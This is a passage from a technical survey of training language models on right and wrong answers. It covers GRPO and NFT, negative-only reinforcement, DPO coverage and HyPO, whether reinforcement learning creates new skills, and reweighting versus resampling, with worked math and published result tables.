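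Setting the share of wrong solutions by choosing which solutions to store worked slightly but consistently better than setting it with a baseline. One sampling scheme kept the first right solution to each problem and filled the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. After several rounds, this scheme reached 79.6% on the grade-school problems, compared with 75.4% for solutions drawn at random.

### A supervised loss for wrong answers

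Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is widely used for problems with checkable answers. It scores each sampled answer against the others for the same prompt by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a share $s$ of the group is right, each right answer gets the weight $\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{s/(1-s)}$. With four right answers out of ten, these weights are 1.22 and −0.82. The weights in a group always sum to zero, and a group that is entirely right or entirely wrong has no effect. Like PPO, GRPO takes several steps on each batch and ignores a token once its probability has moved too far in the intended direction.

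Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, reach almost the same method from supervised learning. Their starting point is that the old policy is a mixture of its right and wrong answers:

$$\pi_{\text{old}}(y) = s\,\pi^+(y) + (1-s)\,\pi^-(y).$$

Here $s$ is the model's success rate on the prompt, $\pi^+$ is the old policy restricted to right answers and $\pi^-$ the old policy restricted to wrong ones. Keeping only the correct answers, also called rejection fine-tuning, trains the model $\pi$ towards $\pi^+$. Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT) also rearranges the mixture to express a policy for wrong answers in terms of the model in training:

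$$\pi^-_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y) - s\,\pi(y)}{1-s}.$$

The program applies log loss to this implicit negative policy on the wrong answers. Training $\pi^-_\theta$ to predict these answers better makes $\pi$ less likely to produce them.

Suppose B and C are right in the running example and A is wrong, so that $s = 0.4$. The loss on A is $-\log(1 - \tfrac23 \pi(A))$, a softer version of unlikelihood that stays finite even when $\pi(A) = 1$. Chen and colleagues prove that training on wrong answers alone, with unlimited data, leads to $\pi^+$, which is 75% B and 25% C. Their proof assumes that $\pi^-_\theta$ is a probability distribution, but the loss doesn't enforce this. A policy that always answers B has the same loss on A as $\pi^+$, even though it makes $\pi^-_\theta(B)$ negative. The wrong answers therefore determine only that A should have zero probability. The right answers,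 which the full method also uses, determine the split between B and C.

On fresh answers, the score identity explains how NFT relates to GRPO. Let $G$ be the policy gradient for a reward of 1 on right answers. The right answers contribute $G$. Each wrong answer has a weight of $-s/(1-s)$, and together they contribute $\tfrac{s}{1-s}G$, in the same direction. The total is

$$\frac{G}{1-s}.$$

Multiplying each prompt's loss by $\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$ gives $G/\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, the expected GRPO step. Chen and colleagues show that the match holds for every individual batch, as long as the model hasn't changed since it produced the answers. Once it has changed, GRPO cuts off the gradient abruptly, while NFT reduces it gradually.

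They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and a general 32-billion-parameter model for about 5,000 steps. These are average accuracies on six mathematics tests, and DAPO is an improved version of GRPO:

| Method | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 29.6% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 48.3% | 52.8% |
| GRPO | 49.5% | – |
| DAPO | 51.2% | 59.9% |
| NFT | 51.7% | 59.2% |

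Training on right answers alone achieved more than three quarters of the gain. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the rest to the information in wrong answers. But in these runs they weighted each prompt by $1-s$ for NFT and by 1 for rejection fine-tuning. According to the formula above, both methods then have an expected step of $G$ on fresh answers, apart from small corrections for group size. The gap of 3.4 points in one model and 6.4 in the other must therefore come from something outside the expected on-policy gradient. One possible cause is stale data, since the program took 16 steps on each batch of answers.

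### Training on only right or only wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, ran the most direct comparison. They trained one copy of a model only on its right answers and another only on its wrong ones. The expected losses are

$$L_{\text{right}} = -\sum_{y\ \text{right}} \pi(y), \qquad L_{\text{wrong}} = \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi(y).$$

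Since the probabilities sum to 1, $L_{\text{wrong}} = 1 + L_{\text{right}}$. The two losses differ by a constant on every prompt, so their exact gradients are identical at every parameter setting. In the running example with B and C right, both losses give the step (−0.24, 0.18, 0.06).

The trained models were nevertheless quite different. The researchers measured pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on 7,500 problems from the MATH collection, the results were:

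| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Wrong answers, plus right ones at weight 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Both copies became much better at solving problems on the first attempt. But the copy trained on right answers lost variety, and with 256 attempts it solved fewer MATH problems than the untrained model. The copy trained on wrong answers had neither problem. The MATH results are better evidence than the AIME results, because AIME has only 30 problems and its pass@256 figures differ by three or four problems at most. With another model, Qwen3-4B, training on wrong answers raised pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO, while training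 on right answers brought no improvement.

The last row of the table is another case of the same puzzle. Giving right answers a tenth of the weight only multiplies the exact gradient by a constant, so changing the step size should reproduce any effect it has.

### Why the runs diverged

Zhu, Xia and colleagues explain the difference by looking at the effect of a single sampled answer. Rewarding a right answer lowers the scores of all the others, including other right ones, whereas penalising a wrong answer raises the scores of all the others in proportion to their current probability. In the example, rewarding a sampled B changes the scores of A, B and C by (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1), so C's score falls even though C is also right. Penalising a sampled A changes them by (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), so C's score rises.

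This is correct for each sample, but the difference disappears in the average, because C gains whenever the program samples C itself. The explanation therefore depends on the program seeing few answers, in these runs eight per prompt. With one sampled answer per step, the variance of the step, summed over the three scores, is 0.29 for training on right answers and 0.06 for training on wrong ones. Most of the extra noise moves probability back and forth between B and C, and a lucky run of Bs can make C too rare to reappear. (The example favours wrong answers because there is only one of them. With one right answer and many wrong ones, the noise would be on the other side.)

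Training on both positive and negative examples reduces this side effect. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* points out that the two kinds push the scores of unsampled answers in opposite directions. If a batch contains one A and one B, C's score changes by $0.1 - 0.1 = 0$, much as in the DPO gradient.

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how negative weights affect a single training step. For each problem, they reset the model, sampled eight answers, took one GRPO step and measured how much the log-probability of the right answers changed. Then they repeated the step with all negative weights set to zero. The log-probability of right answers rose far more without the negative weights, several times as much on many problems. With the negative weights, some right answers became less likely, typically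 when the wrong answers were nearly correct and shared most of the right answers' reasoning.

Each of these steps used fresh answers, so the difference can't come from stale data, but it could come from having only eight samples. The test measured only the right answers that the program had just trained on, where positive weights act most directly, so it doesn't show what happened to other right answers. Over a full training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the negative weights lowered average performance by 1.3%, so a bigger rise in the sampled answers didn't make a better model.

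Several details of the runs by Zhu, Xia and colleagues could also have made the two copies diverge. Their program split each batch of answers into smaller ones and took several steps before sampling again, but the score identity holds only for the first step. The optimiser also rescales each step using recent gradients, which can turn a difference in noise into a difference in direction.

The loss they used also divides each answer's contribution by its length $T$, which breaks the equality even with unlimited fresh samples. The average of $\tfrac1T \nabla \log \pi$ over the model's own answers is the gradient of the average of $1/T$ rather than zero. Training on right answers therefore has the same expected step as training on wrong ones, plus an extra push towards shorter answers. How much this contributed would depend on how much the lengths vary.

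### Signed weights over longer runs

Zhu, Xia and colleagues link the better pass@256 to entropy, which stayed near its original level during training on wrong answers and dropped quickly during training on right ones. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examined this link with many weighting schemes, using 25,000 programming problems and models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The balance between positive and negative weights predicted entropy, but entropy didn't correlate with pass@100 or learning speed, so keeping it high isn't enough to preserve the variety of correct solutions.

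Heavy negative weights also caused problems in their runs. In one series, they divided GRPO's negative weights by a number $\delta$. When $\delta$ was above 1, which shrinks the negative weights, the right answers dominated and entropy collapsed. With $\delta$ below 1, the models learned quickly at first, but later the reward declined and pass@100 fell. By then the total change to the model's output layer was close to rank one, with a single direction holding 78% to 96% of it, compared with about 62% under balanced weights.

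Decugis and colleagues trace this to the variety of wrong answers. Right solutions to a problem resemble each other inside the network, while wrong ones differ in many unrelated ways. When the program adds up many penalties, the unrelated parts cancel and leave only what the mistakes have in common, which here was mainly a push against tokens that aren't code. Zhu, Xia and colleagues report a consistent limitation in their own work. After hundreds of steps on wrong answers alone, performance declined noticeably, and including right answers at a weight of 0.1 prevented the decline.

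The score identity implies that dividing the negative weights by $\delta$ multiplies the exact gradient for a problem with success rate $s$ by $1 - s + s/\delta$. With $\delta = 0.5$, this factor is 1.1 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 1.9 for one it solves 90% of the time. Heavier penalties on mistakes therefore also shift training towards easy problems. Some of the effects that Decugis and colleagues attribute to the sign of the weights may come from this shift, which positive weights alone could produce.

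The paper's own method, FADE, changes the weights during training. It starts by balancing the positive and negative weights and emphasizing hard problems, then strengthens the negative weights only after entropy falls below a target. With FADE, the 7-billion-parameter model reached its best pass@1 score 20,000 steps earlier than with the best fixed weights, and the 32-billion-parameter model reached its best 2,000 steps earlier.

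## What can reweighting a fixed dataset not reach?

Weights, whether positive or negative, apply only to answers already in the data. Suppose a dataset for the running example contains A and B but not C. Log loss pulls the model towards the weighted frequencies $q(y) \propto w_y\,\mu(y)$, where $\mu(y)$ is the frequency of answer $y$ in the data and $w_y \ge 0$ is its weight. Since $\mu(C) = 0$, $q(C)$ is zero for every choice of weights. The rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, so the mean reward under $q$ can't exceed 1, while a policy that always answers C gets 2.

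Training on such data also makes C less likely. Each step changes the three scores by $q - \pi$, which is −0.1 for C at the start, and C's score keeps falling until its probability reaches zero. A negative weight on A would raise C's score, but it would raise it by the same amount even if C were the worst answer.

### When the answer is rare

If C is in the data but rare, weights can specify the right target, but they leave fewer examples to learn from. Among 1,000 answers from the starting policy, about 100 are Cs. To make C the whole target, the designer gives each C a weight of $1/0.1 = 10$ and every other answer a weight of 0. The weights still add up to about 1,000, but only the Cs contribute to training. This matters when C stands for a class of answers, such as all the correct solutions to a problem, because the model then has to learn the whole class from about 100 examples.

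The effective sample size measures this loss. If every example carries independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, a weighted average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2 / (\sum_i w_i)^2$, while an unweighted average of $n$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The weighted data are therefore worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

unweighted examples. For the target that always answers C, this is $1000^2/(100 \times 10^2) = 100$.

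When the weights are the ratios $q(y)/\mu(y)$, the effective sample is about $n$ divided by the average ratio over answers drawn from the target. That average can't exceed the largest ratio, so a coverage ratio of 10 leaves an effective sample of at least about 100 out of 1,000. Less extreme targets leave a larger effective sample. For a target of 60% B and 40% C, the weights are 2 and 4, the average ratio is 2.8, and the effective sample is about 357.

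The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so ratios grow quickly as answers get longer. If a target makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely than the data do, the ratio for the answer is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. If every answer the target would produce had a ratio that large, a million stored answers would be as useful as about 58 drawn from the target.

### Two kinds of coverage

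In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song and colleagues use coverage to compare DPO with online RLHF. They assume that the answers in the preference data come from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Global coverage means that a single number bounds $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for every answer and every possible policy $\pi$. In the running example that number is 10, because a policy that always answers C gives that answer 10 times as often as the reference policy does. If the reference policy never gave C, no finite number would work.

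Local coverage requires a bound only for policies whose divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ stays below some limit. With a limit of 0.5, C's probability can rise from 0.1 to about 0.495, so the bound is about 5. If the reference policy never gives C, any policy that does has infinite divergence and is excluded, so a local bound can exist even when a global one doesn't.

Both methods learn rewards that are accurate on average over the reference policy's answers, but the trained policy gives those answers in different proportions. The coverage ratio limits how much the average error can grow when the proportions change. Song and colleagues prove that if the learned rewards have a typical error of $e$ on the data, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most on the order of the global ratio times $e$. For RLHF, the bound uses the local ratio instead.

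RLHF can manage with local coverage because its policy can't move arbitrarily far. The reference policy itself has a penalty of zero, so the trained policy must earn enough extra reward to pay for its own penalty. If the reward model's outputs lie between $-R$ and $R$, the extra reward is at most $2R$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

DPO has no such guarantee, as an example with three answers shows. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B but never C. DPO's implied reward for an answer is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant. Suppose training leaves this value 0.1 too low for both A and B. With $\beta = 1$, the policy gives A and B only $e^{-0.1} = 90.5\%$ of the probability they should have, and C gets the other 9.5%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same error gives C 63%.

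The preference loss doesn't reflect the problem because it depends only on the difference between A and B. Yet the KL penalty is infinite, since the policy now gives an answer that the reference policy never gives. Online training computes the penalty on the model's own samples, so it would soon sample C and bring its probability back down.

It is less clear how much this separation matters for a real language model, which gives every answer some probability and so keeps the penalty finite. If C had a reference probability of $10^{-12}$, giving it 9.5% would add only about 2.4 to the divergence. The local condition is also weaker than its name suggests, because the divergence can be small even when the ratio for one answer is large. Raising one answer from one in a million to 1% produces a divergence of only 0.08, but the ratio is 10,000. Song and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and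 point out that RLHF would fail on the same counterexample if the reward model could give C an unlimited score.

### Measuring the penalty on fresh answers

Their analysis suggests a repair for DPO, called Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). It keeps the DPO loss on the recorded pairs and adds the penalty $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which the program estimates from new answers it samples during training. HyPO needs neither labels for these answers nor a reward model. A training step on the penalty is a step on log loss over the new answers, with each answer weighted by $-\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so an answer that has become much more likely than under the reference policy gets a large negative weight.

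Song and colleagues trained two sizes of model to summarize Reddit posts, with three runs of each method:

| Model size | Measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| 1.4 billion | KL divergence from the reference policy | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| 2.8 billion | KL divergence from the reference policy | 69.0 | 49.0 |

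The gains in win rate are modest compared with the variation between runs, whose standard deviation was about 2 points in most cases. In a test on general conversation, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark of 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On a second benchmark, it scored 8.10 before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO.

HyPO still did worse at summarization than PPO, which uses both a reward model and fresh answers. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better. If so, poor coverage is only part of the reason DPO falls behind.

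### Generalizing beyond the data

The limit on weights applies to the training target, which a neural network doesn't always reach. The weights provide no information about an answer absent from the data, but the model may still score that answer correctly because it uses the same parameters to score answers that are present.

The earlier example with D, E and F shows how. D's score is $u$, F's is $v$, and E's is halfway between them. If the true rewards follow the same pattern, the reward of F follows from the other two:

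$$r(F) = 2\,r(E) - r(D) = 2 \times 5.5 - 1 = 10.$$

The data determine F's reward even though they contain no F. Coverage here depends on the features the model uses, and two different answers are enough to determine its two parameters. But extrapolating to F magnifies errors. If the estimates of $r(D)$ and $r(E)$ have independent errors with the same variance, the error in $r(F)$ has five times that variance. And if F breaks the pattern, the model will assign it a wrong reward with high confidence.

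In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far supervised fine-tuning generalizes. They invented thousands of biographies and wrote questions that follow a chain of relations, such as the occupation of a person's business partner. To answer, a model had to combine facts memorized in training with facts given in the prompt. A 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on such questions answered 90% correctly when only the people were new, 76% when the chain was a new combination of familiar relations, and 18% when the chain included a relation that had never appeared in a training question.

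A network trained on fixed data can therefore give correct answers that no record contains. The weights on the records don't guarantee this, and how far it extends depends on the network and on how closely the new questions resemble the old ones.

### Does reinforcement learning escape?

Reinforcement learning collects new data as the model changes, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of answers, but it still depends on what the starting model can produce. With a KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so an answer with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

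A softmax model gives every answer a nonzero probability, but with rewards of 0 and 1, that probability can grow by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a one-in-a-thousand solution can become dominant, but a one-in-a-trillion solution stays very rare.

The same formula keeps the ratio between two equally good answers fixed. If B and C both count as correct in the running example, B stays three times as likely as C. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, blame this multiplication for the neglect of rare solutions. Their remedy multiplies the reference policy by a guide function $g(y)$, which is larger for underexplored answers, for instance those that pass through points where the model was unsure how to continue. The optimum becomes proportional to

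$$g(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

This has the same effect as adding a bonus of $\beta \log g(y)$ to the reward. An answer with zero probability stays at zero, but a rare one can become more likely. In tests on mathematics with three reinforcement learning algorithms, the method improved both the success rate on a single attempt and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

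In practice, sampling is often a tighter limit than the penalty, because an answer's reward has no effect until the program draws that answer. Lee and colleagues restate a related 2025 theorem by Fang Wu and colleagues. It uses a threshold probability so small that the training samples would not reveal an answer below it. Under the theorem's assumptions, no correct answer that starts below this threshold ends up above it. The sampling assumption is necessary because the formula for the optimum allows much larger rises. If the training procedure doesn't meet the assumptions, the theorem doesn't rule out answers gaining probability through shared parameters, as F did.

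### Which tokens do trained models choose?

Several measurements from 2026 compare trained models with their starting points, token by token. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One version was trained with DAPO, which had no KL penalty, and the other with SimpleRL, a more restrictive method. The researchers computed what the trained model and the base model each predicted at every position in solutions the trained models had written.

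The base and trained models' predictions were almost the same at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Where they clearly differed, the trained model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. At these positions, about 5% of DAPO's most likely tokens had a probability below 0.01 in the base model, compared with almost none of SimpleRL's.

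Despite these figures, the base model may be very unlikely to write the same solutions itself. In another test, the base model wrote the solutions, but the SimpleRL model's token replaced its own wherever the two models clearly disagreed. Changing an average of 38 tokens per solution, about 4% of the total, raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from 8% to more than 25%, the SimpleRL model's level. If the base model gave each of those tokens a probability of one third, it would choose all 38 about once in $10^{18}$ attempts. Its chance of answering correctly is higher, because other solutions also lead to correct answers. But there can be long solutions that the base model would almost never write, even though every token in them is plausible.

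In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two other models, which they trained on either mathematics or instruction following. At the positions where the trained and base models' predictions differed most, the trained model's top prediction was among the base model's top three 89% to 99% of the time.

The clearest exception was the first token of an answer. After training on instructions, both models preferred to begin their responses to competition problems with "Answer", which leads straight to a result without any working. The trained models' favourite first tokens had median ranks of 14.5 and 18 in the two base models, with average probabilities of 1.9% and 0.4%. When Wei and colleagues forced the trained models to open with step-by-step reasoning instead, the models solved more problems within 32 attempts,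 so promoting one token had changed which solutions they could reach.

### Training can narrow the support

Reinforcement learning can also make good answers harder to sample than they were at the start. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. A solver can list every valid solution, so they could count how many of them a model finds in 320 attempts. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, the results were:

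| Measure | Step 50 | Step 275 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 5.1% | 28.5% |
| Problems solved within 256 attempts | 59.6% | 38.5% |
| Share of all valid solutions found | 33.7% | 11.1% |

The optimum under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's ratios between equally rewarded answers, so its formula doesn't explain this narrowing among correct solutions. Zhou and Li point to sampling. If the model rarely tries one way of starting the puzzle, that way gets few updates, so an early disadvantage can grow.

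The model could still finish those solutions. For openings that it rarely chose, it completed a solution of the required kind 1.8% of the time on its own, and 21.2% of the time when the researchers supplied the first number and operation. At step 50, the rate with a supplied opening was only 11.3%, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions while becoming less likely to start them. Blending some of its later layers with those from step 50 increased the share of solutions found by 37% without lowering its success on a single attempt.

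This kind of narrowing can hinder later training on a different task. Wei and colleagues trained a model on instructions and then on mathematics, and sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. When the mathematics training began, 33.6% of problems had the mixture of right and wrong solutions that a group-based method such as GRPO needs. After 20 steps, only 1.6% did, and 50.8% still had no right solution. Wei and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so the exact figures may not generalize.

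### Can reinforcement learning teach a new skill?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. A common test compares the model before and after training, with many attempts at each problem. If the original model catches up given enough attempts, training probably just made known solutions more frequent. Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025, but Yuan and colleagues reported evidence the same year that reinforcement learning can add abilities. They taught a model individual functions, such as $f$ and $g$, but withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings.

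In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got a conflicting result. Their problems involve arithmetic with 11 relabelled numbers, and the harder ones chain several problems so that each uses the previous one's answer. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on single problems and then applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five. Accuracy on the chains didn't improve. When the fine-tuning data also included chains of two, reinforcement learning substantially improved accuracy on the longer chains.

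Another of their experiments shows how a missing method can limit a model. Some problems ask for the result of a calculation, which suits working forwards. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which suits working backwards. A model trained only on forward solutions scored 10.7% on the second kind before reinforcement learning and 11.0% afterwards. A model trained on both methods, assigned at random to the problems, learned to match the method to the problem, and its score on the second kind rose from 27.1% to 94.1%.

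Cheng and colleagues agree with Yuan and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model separately on two component skills, recalling memorized facts and reading facts from the prompt. Reinforcement learning on questions that needed both skills then nearly doubled its accuracy. The resulting model was still much more accurate than the model before reinforcement learning, even when both had 512 attempts per question. A model first fine-tuned on the combined questions gained little from reinforcement learning, and the version before reinforcement learning matched it within 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new skills if the model has mastered the components first.

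### What separates the experiments

The starting points were far apart. Before reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues' model with the two component skills already answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions correctly, so nearly every batch of attempts contained successes to reinforce. Their result shows that a skill can spread from questions the model sometimes answers correctly to questions it failed in all 512 attempts, but not that reinforcement learning can begin without any successes.

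Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, varied the starting point directly in a setting modelled on Yuan and colleagues' experiment. One operation rotates a string of five digits, and the other adds three to its first digit. Three small models learned to perform each operation almost perfectly. Some versions also saw 100 examples that combined the operations. Qu then gave every version the same reinforcement learning on combined problems. These are the success rates per attempt on new combined problems:

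| Model | Separate operations only, before and after | With 100 combined examples, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0%, 0% | 6.4%, 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0%, 0% | 4.6%, 31.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0%, 47.6% | 54.8%, 97.9% |

Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began. These few successes were enough to start with, but they didn't show up in the test on new problems, which is why Gemma seemed to learn the combination from nothing. The other two models knew the parts equally well, but that was not enough for them to learn the combination.

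Qu's account would reconcile the results if Yuan and colleagues' model also combined the functions correctly now and then during training. Only successes in which the model used the skill should count, though, because rewarding a lucky guess doesn't reinforce the ability to solve the chain. This distinction matters for Krishnamurthy and colleagues' results because their problems have only 11 possible answers. A random guess is right about 9% of the time, so their model probably received some rewards on the long chains by guessing.

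### How many successes are enough?

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) estimated the number in a puzzle world they controlled completely. A player has to open a locked chest. The key usually works, but in a few games the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, opens it. After two failures with the key, switching tools is the better choice. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million such games and varied how often the games showed an early switch.

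Reinforcement learning then used groups of attempts at the same puzzle. A group teaches the model to switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. If a single attempt does so with probability $p$, a group of $N$ attempts contains a success with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

The sum of these probabilities over all the groups in a run is the expected number of successful groups, which the researchers could compute before training. Across 400 runs, this number predicted which models would learn to switch. A model had a 10% chance of learning to switch with about 10 expected successful groups, a 50% chance with 35, and a 90% chance with 80.

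When the total number of attempts is fixed, more attempts per puzzle can be worse because they leave fewer puzzles. With 102,400 attempts in total, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch when the groups had 4 or 16 attempts, but only 1 of 10 did when the groups had 256, which covered only 400 puzzles. If the lock has changed in 5% of those puzzles, only about 20 groups can contain a useful success, however many attempts each group has. Showing the same 400 puzzles eight times raised the number of successful runs from 1 of 10 to all 10.

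The threshold of 35 successful groups is specific to this puzzle and training method. Changing the learning rate, optimizer or model size shifted it, although the number of successful groups remained the right predictor. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded, it would take about 4,400 groups of 8 attempts to get 35 successful groups on average.

In this world too, learning spread beyond the actions that had earned rewards. In most runs, the model learned to switch tools for all nine tested rules or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned, from successes on other rules, a general habit of changing tools after repeated failure.

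When successes were too rare, reinforcement learning made the problem worse. None of 90 models learned the switch when it appeared in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the original games. The key still won most games, so training reinforced it and cut the models' already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 models learned the switch when it appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, almost exactly the number predicted. If the switch were ten times rarer, half the models would be predicted to learn it with about 40 times the original amount of training. Supplying the missing answers can take much less work than waiting for a model to find them. In Qu's experiment, Qwen3-1.7B solved none of the combined problems in 9,600 attempts, and 100 worked examples raised its success rate to 6.4% before any reinforcement learning.

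## Do the equivalences hold when real networks are trained?

Two procedures with the same expected gradient can still produce different networks, because real training takes a limited number of noisy steps and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) may rescale each step. Both affect even the simplest equivalence, between weighting an example more heavily and drawing it more often.

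### Ten times the weight or ten times the draws

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population but only 1% of the dataset. A designer can correct this by weighting the group's examples by 10 (and all others by 0.9/0.99 ≈ 0.91) or by drawing the group's examples ten times as often. Consider a parameter that only this group affects, with a gradient of 1 on each of its examples. Weighting gives a gradient of 10 on 1% of steps, and resampling gives a gradient of 1 on 10% of steps. The average gradient is 0.1 with either method, but the variance is 0.99 with weighting and 0.09 with resampling.

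*Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that this extra noise can change where training ends. Its example has one parameter $\theta$ and two groups, which make up 40% and 60% of the population but 90% and 10% of the data. The first group's loss is lowest at $\theta = -1$ and the second's at $\theta = 1$. Each group affects training only on its own side of zero. The population's loss is lowest at $\theta = 1$, and the correct weights are $0.4/0.9 \approx 0.44$ and $0.6/0.1 = 6$.

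Near $\theta = 1$, only the second group moves the parameter. With a step size of 0.5, an unweighted draw from this group halves the distance to 1. A draw with weight 6 multiplies the distance by $1 - 0.5 \times 6 = -2$, so the parameter overshoots and lands twice as far away on the other side. Averaged over all draws, each step multiplies the squared distance by

- $0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.55$ with resampling
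- $0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.30$ with reweighting

The resampled run settles at 1. In a simulation, a weighted run that started at 1.1 ended up at −1, the worse solution, after a few steps.

A step size below 1/3 would make the weighted run stable here. An and colleagues argue that smaller steps don't fully solve the problem, because the noise is greater around the better solution and can eventually push the parameter away from it. In a second example, with a step size of 0.12, a weighted run again left the better solution. But the expected time to escape grows exponentially as the step size shrinks, so with small enough steps, a run of realistic length would stay near the better solution.

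They also trained small neural networks on real data, including one that predicted which customers would sign up for a bank deposit. Averaged over ten runs, its chance of ranking a random customer who signed up above a random one who did not was 0.928 without correction, 0.931 with weights and 0.952 with resampling.

In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference in speed for translation models, but both methods reached the same loss on new sentences given enough steps. They trained models to translate English into Czech, with 56 million sentence pairs, and into Romanian, with 600,000. Drawing Romanian more often reduced the loss faster than giving it a larger weight. It also made the gradient's size vary less between batches, with a variance of 0.62 compared with 2.25. When they paired Romanian with French, heavy resampling made the model overfit Romanian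 before it had finished learning French. Their remedy is to draw the rare language often at first and return to its natural frequency later.

Resampling does not always reduce noise. If the rare group's gradients are much smaller than the others, weighting them more heavily can make the steps more equal in size and lower the variance, as in Fujimoto and colleagues' theorem.

### Why weights can fade

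The reverse can happen too: very different weights can produce nearly the same network. Take a classifier with the score $wx + b$, one positive example at $x = 1$ and one negative example at $x = -1$. An example's margin is its score in the correct direction, here $w + b$ for the positive example and $w - b$ for the negative one. The log loss on a margin $m$ is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, which is close to $e^{-m}$ when $m$ is large. If the positive example has a weight of 10, its loss is about

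$$10\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - 2.3)}.$$

The weight therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 2.3. Training compensates by making the positive margin 2.3 larger than the negative one, which gives $b = 1.15$. The boundary between the two predictions is where the score is zero, at $x = -1.15/w$.

But log loss keeps falling as $w$ grows, so $w$ never stops growing. The boundary is at −0.23 when $w = 5$ and at −0.06 when $w = 20$, and it approaches 0, which is as far as possible from both examples. This is the largest-margin solution, and any positive example weights lead to it. The boundary approaches 0 very slowly because $w$ grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Reaching $w = 20$ takes about three million times as many steps as reaching $w = 5$.

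More generally, when a linear model can classify all its training examples correctly (the data are separable), gradient descent on log loss tends towards the largest-margin solution, the boundary whose nearest points are as far away as possible. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a short argument that weights don't matter in the limit. A whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating an example, and repeating an example does not move this boundary. The same argument applies to drawing an example more often.

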